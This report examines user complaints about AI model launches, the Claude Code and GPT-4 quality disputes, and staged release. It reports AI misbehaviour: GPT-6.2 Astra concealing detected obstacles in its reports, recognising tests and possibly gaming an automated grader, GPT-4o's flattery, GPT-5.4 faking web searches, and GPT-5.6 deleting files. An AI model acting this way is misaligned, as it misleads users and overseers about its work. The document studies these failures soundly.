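People's complaints soon after the releases of GPT-4o and GPT-5 were largely the same as their complaints over a longer period. Rahimzadeh and colleagues repeated their analysis of themes with periods one-fifth as long, which shortened OpenAI's from 46 days to about nine. The changes over the short and long periods correlated at 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5. The correlation was 0.55 for GPT-5.1 and between 0.28 and 0.34 for Claude 4, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3, whose shortened periods contained far fewer posts.

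This result is weaker than a forecast. The first nine days are part of the 46, so the two periods would correlate to some extent anyway. A better test would compare the first nine days with the remaining 37. The comparison also covered only what people discussed, and a theme can stay popular while people become more or less angry about it.

Reddit posts can't show how all users felt, either. People who discuss AI there tend to be technical and quick to try new products, and 85.8% of the posts about OpenAI's models came from a single community, r/ChatGPT. Someone who asked GPT-5 for a recipe and liked the result had little reason to post. The researchers could not identify posts written by AI, and their statistical tests treat every post as independent, although one person may have written several. Negative posts also outnumbered positive ones over the whole study, 38% to 20%, so the change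 in sentiment around a release is more informative than the overall level.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users who wanted GPT-4o back organised on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai and Wu studied that campaign, and *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) covers the first two days of reaction to the model's removal.

| Study | Posts | Period | Main shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naito | 150 | 8–9 August 2025 | Attachment in 78% of Japanese posts and 38% of English ones |
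| Lai | 1,482 | 6–14 August 2025 | Attachment in 27%, dependence for work in 13%, both in 6% |
| Wu | 61,846 | August 2025 to March 2026 | Of posts that gave a reason, 37% cited trust or a relationship and 11% personalised help or shared history |

People who depended on GPT-4o for work had learned its quirks, written instructions to suit it and built routines around the kind of answer it gave. One called it a partner in a creative business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. Others were attached to the model as a companion. One user had named the assistant Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Users also called its successors cold and robotic, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o had been more empathetic.

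The shares differ partly because the researchers counted differently. Lai's coders could not fit 59% of posts into any of their ten categories, since many were little more than slogans. Among the 611 that did fit, 66% expressed attachment to the model and 31% expressed dependence on it for work. Naito put each post into only one category and searched specifically for reactions to the loss of GPT-4o. The gap between Japanese and English posts is large, but it is based on 74 posts in one language and 76 in the other, and it may reflect how people write on X as much as how they felt.

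Wu's study is by far the largest, but its coding is the least certain. The language model GPT-4o mini classified the posts. By publication, Wu had compared the model's coding of people's reasons with one human's coding in a sample of 200 posts, but had not yet checked its coding of what people demanded.

Losing control was a separate grievance. Lai found that 27.7% of posts about a lost choice also made demands about users' rights or their say in decisions, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The share was 51.6% among posts that used the strongest words, such as "forced", but there were only 31 of these. Posts about a lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief. The method probably explains part of the link between lost choice and demands, because Lai identified both by searching for particular words, and a person who writes about losing a choice is likely to mention a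 right to choose.

The demands in Wu's sample are consistent with this. In 46% of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or answer for its decisions, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o restored or kept. They asked for compensation or another remedy for their losses in only about 1%. Only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Anyone who had happily moved to Claude or Gemini had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o, so this low share does not show that people were unwilling to switch.

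All these samples consist of people who commented on losing GPT-4o, and most of them wanted it back. The samples can show what kinds of loss people felt, but not how common those losses were. Wu's 6,270 accounts are about one for every 110,000 weekly users of ChatGPT.

### Trust in a model, a company and a steady tool

People can trust a model to do good work, a company to keep its promises, and a tool to work the same way next month as it does today. A bad launch may damage one kind of trust without affecting the others, and each kind needs a different repair.

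GPT-5's broken router damaged users' trust in the model. Trust in a model may be the easiest kind to win back, because users can see for themselves when the answers improve.

Trust in a company's word depends on what it does later. Altman had promised plenty of notice before removing GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Platformer had argued the previous August that people deserved at least several months, and two weeks is short for someone who has built a working routine over a year. OpenAI also retired GPT-5 on 13 February, 190 days after its troubled launch. It later gave GPT-4.5 users 30 days' notice and o3 users 90 days.

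Some Claude users similarly distrusted what Anthropic told them. After the company marked the August 2025 bug as fixed, Rahimzadeh and colleagues found users who said that the poor results continued and that the denial worried them more than the bug. When Claude 4.1 came out, one of them had advised others to save screenshots as proof in case Anthropic quietly made the model worse. These users may have been wrong about the model, but improving it would not have resolved their complaint, because they did not believe the company.

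A tool can also change while its name stays the same. Wu recounts that in September 2025 OpenAI confirmed ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI had announced this earlier that month as a safety measure. People who had got GPT-4o back could therefore find another model answering when they valued GPT-4o most.

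On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 spent reasoning at two settings and unintentionally shortened it at the Extended setting too. It corrected the mistake on 4 February and explained it in its release notes. For those 25 days, the model spent less time reasoning for users who had chosen Extended, although OpenAI had not retrained it.

### Whether people leave, stay or adapt

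The Reddit and #keep4o studies measured only attitudes that people expressed in public, not whether those people cancelled, used ChatGPT less or came back later. Ticong (2025) mentioned cancellations in a headline, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, but that is of little use without a count and a comparison with an ordinary week. During the same days, Altman said that OpenAI's API traffic had about doubled in 24 hours. Much of the increase probably came from developers trying the new model, so it is weak evidence about subscribers' trust.

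Software records give a better view of behaviour. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes that moved a program off a model its maker was retiring. Among the 2,236 changes that named the new model, only 8% switched to a different company's model, and another 16% added a second company's model alongside the first. The
 rate of switching companies was 7% whether or not the developer's program had broken.

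Customers can stay with a company without trusting it. For a simple program, the typical change added six lines of code, and moving to the same company's next model may require little more than changing the model name. Kim's sample also misses people who abandoned their programs, and it covers developers, whose reasons to stay differ from those of casual ChatGPT users. Still, the finding is a useful check on launch-week anger, because it suggests that a company can badly annoy its customers and keep nearly all of them, at least for a while.

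*State of AI* (2026) examined usage on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach models from many companies. Most groups of new users soon drifted away from a model, but about 40% of each of two groups were still active in the fifth month: those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and those who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. The study's explanation is that these models were the first to handle some job people needed done. That is plausible, but the usage figures alone do not establish it.

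Usage on OpenRouter and opinion on Reddit can diverge. Claude 4 did well on both, but DeepSeek R1 had the worst reception on Reddit, and yet some OpenRouter users who had stopped using it came back around the third month. The Reddit and OpenRouter users were different people, and many of the Reddit complaints were about failing to reach the model, which more servers can fix. A poor reception caused by overloaded servers may therefore do less lasting harm than one caused by the model itself.

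Some early frustration may also fade as people learn how a new model behaves, as Shumer predicted for GPT-5. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat records of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They had settled into regular ways of phrasing requests by the end of their time with GPT-3.5, but with GPT-4 their phrasing began to vary again, about as much as a beginner's. This is evidence that people start exploring again when the model changes. The study did not measure whether they were frustrated while doing so. They had also chosen to try GPT-4, whereas OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to GPT-5 without asking.

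Longer notice seems to help people prepare. Kim estimated that 82% of the changes came late, meaning after the old model had shut down. The figure was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building assistants that had a year's notice. Kim also estimated that doubling the notice lowered the odds of a late change by a little over 60%. Notice does not explain everything, since one OpenAI preview model had 183 days' notice and 97% of the changes were still late. A late change also does not always mean that something broke. Of the genuine late changes that human coders examined, only 40% were repairs to a product in use.

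It is less clear that advance notice restores trust. OpenAI gave no notice before removing GPT-4o in August 2025 and about two weeks' notice before retiring it in February 2026, yet Wu found that #keep4o posts peaked around the February retirement. The two events are not a fair test of notice, because by February the campaign had been organising for six months and the loss was final. Keeping the old model available did not end the dispute either. Posting fell after OpenAI restored GPT-4o, then rose again whenever OpenAI changed how the model worked.

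None of these studies tested whether a candid account of what went wrong brings people back. Altman's admissions about GPT-5 came with a repaired router, higher limits and the return of GPT-4o, so the effect of the admissions alone is unknown. After a fault, a company could test this by giving a random half of the affected users a full explanation and the rest only a notice that the fault was fixed, then comparing how many in each group were still using the model three months later.

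## Whether early complaints name real faults

A company must identify a fault before it can explain it honestly, and people disagree about how much users' first complaints help with that. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* observed that "the worst day to evaluate new models is the day they come out". There is good reason to think so, because a temporary flaw can spoil a first impression, as GPT-5's broken router did.

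First-day praise is no more reliable than early complaints. Platformer quoted several favourable early reviews of GPT-5.6, including one by Katie Parrott of the media company Every, who found the model "persistent when the first approach fails". Matt Shumer lost his files the next day. If an agent does serious damage in one job out of 10,000, a reviewer who gives it 50 jobs has a 99.5% chance of seeing no such damage.

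The opposing view is that users notice problems that a lab's metrics miss, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery in 2025. Someone who works with the same tool all day knows in detail how it normally behaves.

Both views can be partly right, because a complaint often combines a symptom with a guess about its cause. For example, a user might report that the model forgets what it was told an hour ago and conclude that the company has swapped in a cheaper one. When companies have publicly investigated complaints, they have usually confirmed at least some of the symptoms, but the causes have often been ones that no one expected.

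### The GPT-4 dispute of 2023

In mid-2023, many users said that GPT-4, released that March, was getting worse. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice-president, denied it and suggested that people who use a model heavily start to notice faults they had missed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then compared GPT-4's March and June snapshots. When asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The share of programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

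Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two Princeton computer scientists, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that neither result showed a loss of ability. Every number in the first test was prime. The March version tended to answer that a number was prime and the June version that it wasn't, so a test using only composite numbers would have suggested a dramatic improvement. In the programming test, the June version had begun putting its code inside formatting marks that help a chat app display it. The grader tried to run the marks along with the code and counted the reply as a failure.

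When Chen and his colleagues later revised their study, they removed the marks, and 70% of the June version's programs passed, compared with 52% of the March version's. On an even mix of primes and other numbers, accuracy still fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The researchers attributed this partly to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked.

The dispute depended on the difference between ability, meaning what a model can do when prompted in the way that suits it best, and behaviour, meaning what it does with the request it gets. A developer whose software crashed on the new marks had a genuine complaint, even though GPT-4 could program at least as well as before. The developer could fix the crash with a line of code that strips the marks, but no such fix would restore an ability the model had lost.

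### Claude's server faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, people complained that Claude's replies had become worse or inconsistent. Some accused Anthropic of deliberately weakening its models. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the reports at first looked like ordinary variation, but Anthropic eventually found three bugs in the systems that serve Claude.

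*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three bugs. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. Another occasionally inserted the wrong characters, such as Thai or Chinese in an English reply. The third sometimes caused the software to drop the most likely next token.

*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) records that the first bug began on 5 August and grew worse from 29 August until Anthropic fixed it on 4 September. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server during the period. A conversation that reached the wrong server was likely to stay there, so some users could have repeated problems while others noticed none.

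Anthropic's own tests did not clearly reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The company had identified the causes by 12 September, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). It published the postmortem on 17 September, 43 days after the first bug began.

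These flaws were all transient, since Anthropic repaired them without retraining any model. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load, and the three bugs are enough to explain the symptoms. Some of the users who insisted that Claude was still performing badly after Anthropic reported a fix were probably right, because the Sonnet 4 problem grew worse just after a 56.5-hour fault in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 ended on 28 August.

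### Claude Code in spring 2026

The following spring, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become less capable. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced the complaints to three changes in the product.

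| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) | Less intelligent work |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Instruction limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April (4 days) | Poorer code |

Anthropic lowered the default effort deliberately. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally reasoned for so long that the app seemed to have frozen. The company's tests suggested that medium effort would be much faster on most tasks, with slightly worse results. It announced the change in the product and later added notices showing people how to raise the setting, but most users stayed on medium. After further complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

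The second change contained a programming mistake. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, including the reasons for each edit. To reduce the cost of resuming a session left idle for over an hour, engineers meant to clear the old reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, the software cleared it again at every later turn and kept only the latest piece. The model could then continue editing files with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. The bug also prevented the software from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowances so quickly.

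This bug got through human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They later had two Claude models review the faulty code with all the relevant files, and Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change was meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. Anthropic instructed the model to use no more than 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing showed no harm. After users complained, engineers removed the instructions line by line and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed that the word limits had reduced performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew them.

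The word limit was introduced on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone who judged the new model in Claude Code during its first four days was using it with an instruction that worsened its performance. This supports Platformer's warning about launch day, although a 3% fall on one test is too small to explain a very bad first impression.

Most of the complaints in March and early April came from people comparing a tool with how it had worked a few weeks earlier. That is easier than judging an unfamiliar model, so these complaints probably deserved more weight than launch-day reactions. But they were hard to interpret because the three changes affected different people at different times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) noted that the reported symptoms varied widely with when people used the product and which features they relied on. Anthropic had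 begun investigating in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems.

Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, pointed out that the models did not cause these flaws, so they were transient too. Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, which is consistent with lowering the default effort, because the trained model did not change. But users who suspected a deliberate change were partly right, since Anthropic's decision meant that anyone who kept the default setting got weaker work.

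The postmortem may not explain every complaint, because none of the three changes was in effect between 10 and 16 April. People who got poor results that week may not have installed the latest fix, may have hit a fault that nobody has found, or may have come to expect poor results and noticed them more. One user quoted by Fortune welcomed the postmortem but did not trust that Anthropic had dealt with everything.

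Anthropic said that people who sent reports through its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples made the repairs possible. It promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to test every change to the instructions on each model separately.

### When users change as well as the software

OpenAI reached a more mixed conclusion about Codex in autumn 2025. After users complained that the coding agent was getting worse, a team of engineers investigated and described its findings in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*. They found no single large fault but several small ones, including a bug that sometimes made a reply switch languages partway through.

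Some of the decline came from how people used Codex. When a session grows too long for the model to read at once, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, which loses some detail. As users gave Codex longer and harder jobs, more of their sessions were summarized repeatedly, and the results got worse. A user could accurately report that Codex had done worse work in October than in August even if OpenAI had changed nothing. Starting a new session for each task avoids much of the problem, so for many people it was temporary.

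### Why the public cases give no overall rate

These investigations don't show that most waves of complaints are justified, because companies have more reason to publish when they find a bug and can report its cause, date and repair. A company that finds nothing has little reason to publish a long explanation of why its customers were mistaken, and they might not believe it anyway.

If companies publish reports on real faults more often than on false alarms, the public record can greatly overstate how often complaints are right. Suppose 20 of 100 waves of complaints have a real fault behind them. If companies publish postmortems for 16 of those 20, and reports on only two of the 80 false alarms, then 16 of the 18 published cases will confirm the complaint, a rate of 89% when the true rate is 20%.

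The published cases probably also overrepresent transient flaws. An engineer can find the day a server setting changed and show that things improved after it was changed back. Poor judgement or a confusing style is much harder to trace to one decision in training, and the company may just try to do better in the next model. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o's flattery was unusual in tracing a lasting flaw to the rewards used in training.

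### GPT-4o and the complaint of lost empathy

Outsiders sometimes test complaints that a company has not investigated. Many people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o said that its successors had lost its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, by Michael and Anastasia Keeman of Keido Labs, compared GPT-4o with OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and GPT-5-mini, a small model in the GPT-5 family.

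A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten user messages each. Eight concerned mental health, such as panic attacks or the death of someone close, and six involved people treating the AI as a companion. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so every model received the same ones regardless of its earlier replies. Each model went through each conversation five times, which produced 210 conversations and 2,100 replies in total. An automated judge read each reply with the conversation up to that point and scored it from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

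| Quality (average score out of 10) | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance (p = 0.115), and the newer models scored slightly higher. The published averages and spreads give a rough 95% range of −0.13 to +0.33 points for GPT-5-mini's lead over GPT-4o, so any advantage GPT-4o had on this scale was probably tiny. The p-value alone doesn't rule out a larger advantage, because the study could have been too small to detect one.

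The other two qualities did change. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis but worse at avoiding unsafe advice. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6 on the second and third messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. However, GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that the psychologist's scoring guide reserved for professionals. In the conversation about panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with GPT-4o's 9.68.

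This is good evidence against the complaint that newer models had become worse at recognising and responding to feelings. It is weaker evidence against what many users probably meant, that the newer models were less warm than GPT-4o by default. All three models had an instruction to "be warm, helpful, and honest" about their limitations, which could have hidden any such difference.

The study also used the API, where the instructions differ from ChatGPT's, and it did not test the full GPT-5 model that replaced GPT-4o for many users. No human scored the replies, and the first author's company owns the scoring software. Language models used as judges can score a reply highly for its apologetic or confident style rather than its substance.

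The Keemans suggest that people missed GPT-4o because it was less predictable. In their account, people remembered its occasional moments of unusual understanding and didn't notice its failures. The scores support this only modestly. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied a little more than GPT-5-mini's (standard deviations of 0.73 and 0.63), but o4-mini's varied more still, at 0.81, and there was no campaign to save that model. The Keemans reply that few people used o4-mini for personal conversation. The study had no human participants, so it can't show what anyone remembered.

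OpenAI promised to make GPT-5 warmer, which suggests the company also thought the model's manner had changed. As with GPT-4 in 2023, users may have noticed a real difference in behaviour and described it as a lost ability.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

It is still unclear whether the early complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, name real faults. Eight minutes after the launch, Shumer posted that the model was more or less unusable and that he didn't recommend it, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). He had already used the model before its release. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found it very unstable and odd, and called it OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 without an obvious improvement. In July he had described GPT-5.6 Sol as a jump over earlier models, so a general dislike of OpenAI's releases doesn't explain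 his criticism.

Theo Browne, a developer with a large following, called GPT-6.2 Astra the worst model release in OpenAI's history. One of Browne's tests is to have a model rewrite the programming language TypeScript in another language, Rust. Browne had already spent more than $300,000 worth of tokens on the project. Astra worked on it for seven days without making progress, according to 新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026).

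Browne praised the model for finding problems in code that other models had missed, for its work on games and 3D graphics, and for its skill at using a computer. But he complained that it often failed to turn this ability into finished work. Mowshowitz similarly considers the model highly useful to people who can set up tasks to require little judgement.

The early testers may have been describing a slightly different model from the one released. Keverenge suggested that changes OpenAI made in the last three or four days before launch might explain the bad reviews. If Browne's seven-day run ended by launch day, it began no later than 10 November, so at least its first three days came before the changes. But the changes do not seem to have solved the problem, because Mowshowitz still found mostly negative feedback on 27 November, after people had used the public version for ten days.

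新智元 also reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's own engineers had switched from Astra to the fast version of GPT-6.2 Sol for daily work. Even if that is true, they may have switched for speed rather than because of faults in Astra.

OpenAI's tests, published in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), provide firmer evidence for a related complaint. Blocker Deception tests whether a model reports that an obstacle stopped its work. On the coding tasks, 22.28% of the time GPT-6.2 Astra failed to report an obstacle it had detected, compared with 11.09% for GPT-6 Astra.

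For example, a user might ask an agent to compare this year's sales with last year's when last year's file is missing. An honest agent would say it couldn't make the comparison. One that fails the test might deliver a tidy report on this year's sales without mentioning the missing file. To the user, this could easily look like one of the abandoned assignments that early testers described.

The percentages apply only to tasks with an obstacle, so they do not mean the model conceals something in 22% of all its work. If one coding job in ten ran into such an obstacle, GPT-6.2 Astra would leave it out of about 22 reports in every 1,000, and GPT-6 Astra out of about 11. This is a small share, but the user has no easy way to know which reports to distrust. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) advised programmers to run the tests themselves and read the changes before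 accepting them.

The test does not show whether the model gets stuck in loops or writes confusing summaries. Its result was also not typical of the model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the system card that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. This did not reassure Mowshowitz, because he already considered GPT-6 Astra badly aligned. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes those results less reliable.

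OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions. They don't remove the flaw, so some omissions presumably continue. A company that uses the model through the API with its own instructions may not benefit from them.

Astra scored 37.6% for alignment on GDPx, a set of professional tasks run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The previous best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Astra may therefore be better than its rivals at asking before it acts, even if it is worse than its predecessor at reporting what it failed to do.

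It is also cheap for what it can do. It scored 62 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, second to Fable 5.2's 65, and cost an average of $4 per task compared with Fable 5.2's $26.54. Someone who has to repeat a task once or twice might still save money, if they can tell that the first attempt failed.

The low cost might be connected to the complaints. OpenAI advertised both GPT-6.2 models as producing better results with fewer output tokens, and Anthropic had found in April that pressing a model to be brief could make its code worse. Similar pressure might make a model stop too soon or compress its summary too much to follow easily. OpenAI has not confirmed that this happened to Astra. If the pressure comes from ChatGPT's or Codex's instructions, engineers could relax it quickly. But if Astra learned to be brief in training or, as Mowshowitz suspects, learned to satisfy an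 automated grader at the user's expense, a fix for the problems users reported in November will have to wait for another model.

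## What staged access can detect and what it misses

Some early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra encountered its loops and confusing summaries before the public did, and OpenAI released the model anyway. Giving a new model to a few people first protects everyone else only if those people encounter the flaw, somebody recognises it, and the company is willing to stop the release. Laboratories call several different arrangements "staged release", and most were set up for reasons other than finding such flaws.

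### Four practices that share a name

A company can give chosen testers early access, move a random share of its users to the new model, open it to one type of customer first, or wait while a government examines it. Any of these can be a staged release in the strict sense, as long as someone decides before each expansion whether to go ahead.

| Practice | Who gets the model first | What the company can learn | What it will probably miss |
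|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | Reviewers, customers and evaluators it has picked | Faults that experts notice, with good descriptions of them | How common a fault is, and what beginners struggle with |
| Random share of users | Accounts drawn by lot | Whether a measured behaviour is better or worse than under the old model | Anything it doesn't measure, and slow effects |
| Access by type of customer | Vetted security teams, for example | Whether safeguards stop attacks and leave honest work alone | Faults in other kinds of work |
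| Government review | Officials, then customers they approve | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Most rough edges |

When GPT-5.6 came out, Pietro Schirano, who runs MagicPath AI, wrote that he had been testing it for months, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. Someone with months of early access can describe a fault precisely but cannot estimate what share of users it affects.

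The best way to find out whether a new model causes more complaints is to choose at random which users get it. If volunteers try the model and complain more than other users, the model may be worse, or the volunteers may be harder to please. With random selection, the two groups are roughly alike, so a large difference in complaints probably comes from the model.

Limiting access to certain types of customer gives a company more control over misuse. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out Google's rules for doing this. Google checks an organisation's background, and the organisation may give access only to its own cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams and must track their use. But those teams don't use the model to plan lessons or tidy sales spreadsheets, so this kind of access is unlikely to reveal flaws in such work.

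Government review in the United States is based on a June 2026 executive order, which directed agencies to set up a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access (Fortune, 2026). Officials may know about threats that a company doesn't, but they have little reason to check whether a coding agent's summaries are readable.

### From nine months to thirteen days

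OpenAI made staged release widely known with GPT-2 in 2019, although it released progressively larger versions of the model instead of gradually admitting more users. It published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers set during training) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Anyone could download each version. During those nine months, OpenAI watched for misuse and let research partners study the larger versions, and by November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Caution made more sense for GPT-2 than it would for a chatbot, because a company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

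In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers, which let it cut off a customer or replace the model. It admitted developers through a waiting list until November 2021. By 2026, laboratories were giving security teams access first. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes giving Claude Mythos Preview to companies such as Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike to give people who defend important software a head start.

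The stages have become much shorter. GPT-5.6, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon each went from limited to wide release in 13 days, and GPT-6 Astra reached some paying users in about two days. But use can begin before the announced dates. The security company Wiz was already using Argon to find software flaws on 19 August, 55 days before its wide release, according to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals.

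### How many uses it takes to see a fault

Suppose a fault appears in a share p of all uses, and uses are independent. The chance that one use is free of the fault is 1 − p, so the chance that n uses are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

GPT-5.4 misused its browser as a calculator in about 35 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, testers have about a 30% chance of seeing at least one case in 1,000 replies and a 97% chance in 10,000.

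These figures assume that every tester who encounters the fault recognises and reports it. If only one in 20 does, the reported rate is 1.75 per 100,000 uses, and the chance of at least one report in 10,000 uses falls from 97% to 16%. Calculator hacking would be easy to overlook because the model behaved as though it had searched the web.

A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If testers see no cases of a fault in n uses, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, roughly the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. After 1,000 clean uses, the fault could still occur in 300 of every 100,000 uses, more than eight times the rate of calculator hacking.

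A company's jobs share code, instructions and permissions, so they are not fully independent. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of jobs per company and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between companies. If 20 companies each run 500 jobs and ρ is only 0.02, the divisor is about 11, so the 10,000 jobs give about as much information as 900 independent ones.

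### How many it takes to see a change

Seeing a fault once does not tell a company whether the new model is worse than the old one. It needs to compare two groups, with enough tasks in each to tell a real increase from luck. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when the models are equal, and want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size, which they call 80% power. If p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one, the number of tasks needed in each group is about

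n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. The table applies the formula to faults that become about twice as common.

| Old rate | New rate | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 11.09% | 22.28% | 170 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.035% | 0.07% | 67,000 |

The top row shows the rise in unreported obstacles from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. If one ordinary job in ten contains an obstacle, a company would need about 1,700 jobs in each group to detect this rise, which is not many for a popular coding agent.

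Visible flaws are common almost by definition, since ordinary users notice them within days, so when a company misses one during staged access, the reason is seldom that it had too few testers. A small group of testers is much more likely to miss rare disasters, such as a model deleting a user's files.

### What a large sample can still miss

Staged access can miss flaws that the company's metrics don't capture. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update missed the model's flattery because it recorded what users liked and how often they came back. Confusing summaries could go undetected in the same way, since someone who has to reread a summary and ask questions about it may be counted as highly engaged.

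Some effects also take time to appear, no matter how many people use the model. Testing a model with a million people for two days cannot show how they will feel about it in the fourth week, when some have come to depend on it and others have found errors in reports they trusted. Other problems shrink over the same weeks as people learn how the model works. A 13-day stage ends before either process is complete.

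Testers chosen for early access may never encounter a fault that is common among other users. Most of GPT-5.6's file deletions happened when Codex had full access to a user's computer. Suppose the fault occurred in one of every 2,000 jobs run with full access and never in a sandbox. If a quarter of 10,000 test jobs ran with full access, testers would have a 71% chance of seeing at least one deletion. If every test job came from companies whose security rules required a sandbox, the chance would be zero no matter how many jobs they ran.

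A small stage puts little load on the servers, so its testers may get fast, complete replies from a system that slows down or cuts people off once everyone has access. These problems are usually temporary, but they can still spoil a launch.

Measuring a fault well changes nothing unless someone has the authority to act on it. The company or the government wanted something different from each of the three main staged releases of 2026, and that largely determined which faults anyone was ready to act on.

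### GPT-5.6 waits for the US government

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies after two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026) reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

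The government wanted to limit misuse and test the security of new models before they spread more widely, Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI had been showing officials GPT-5.6 for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI also used the stage to look for one kind of flaw, new safeguards that block or delay honest work. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) warned that this might happen, and the company wanted to find out "whether legitimate users can still complete normal work reliably and efficiently". Most of the effort it described, however, went into preventing misuse. It had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an AI chip, for automated attempts to find ways around the safeguards.

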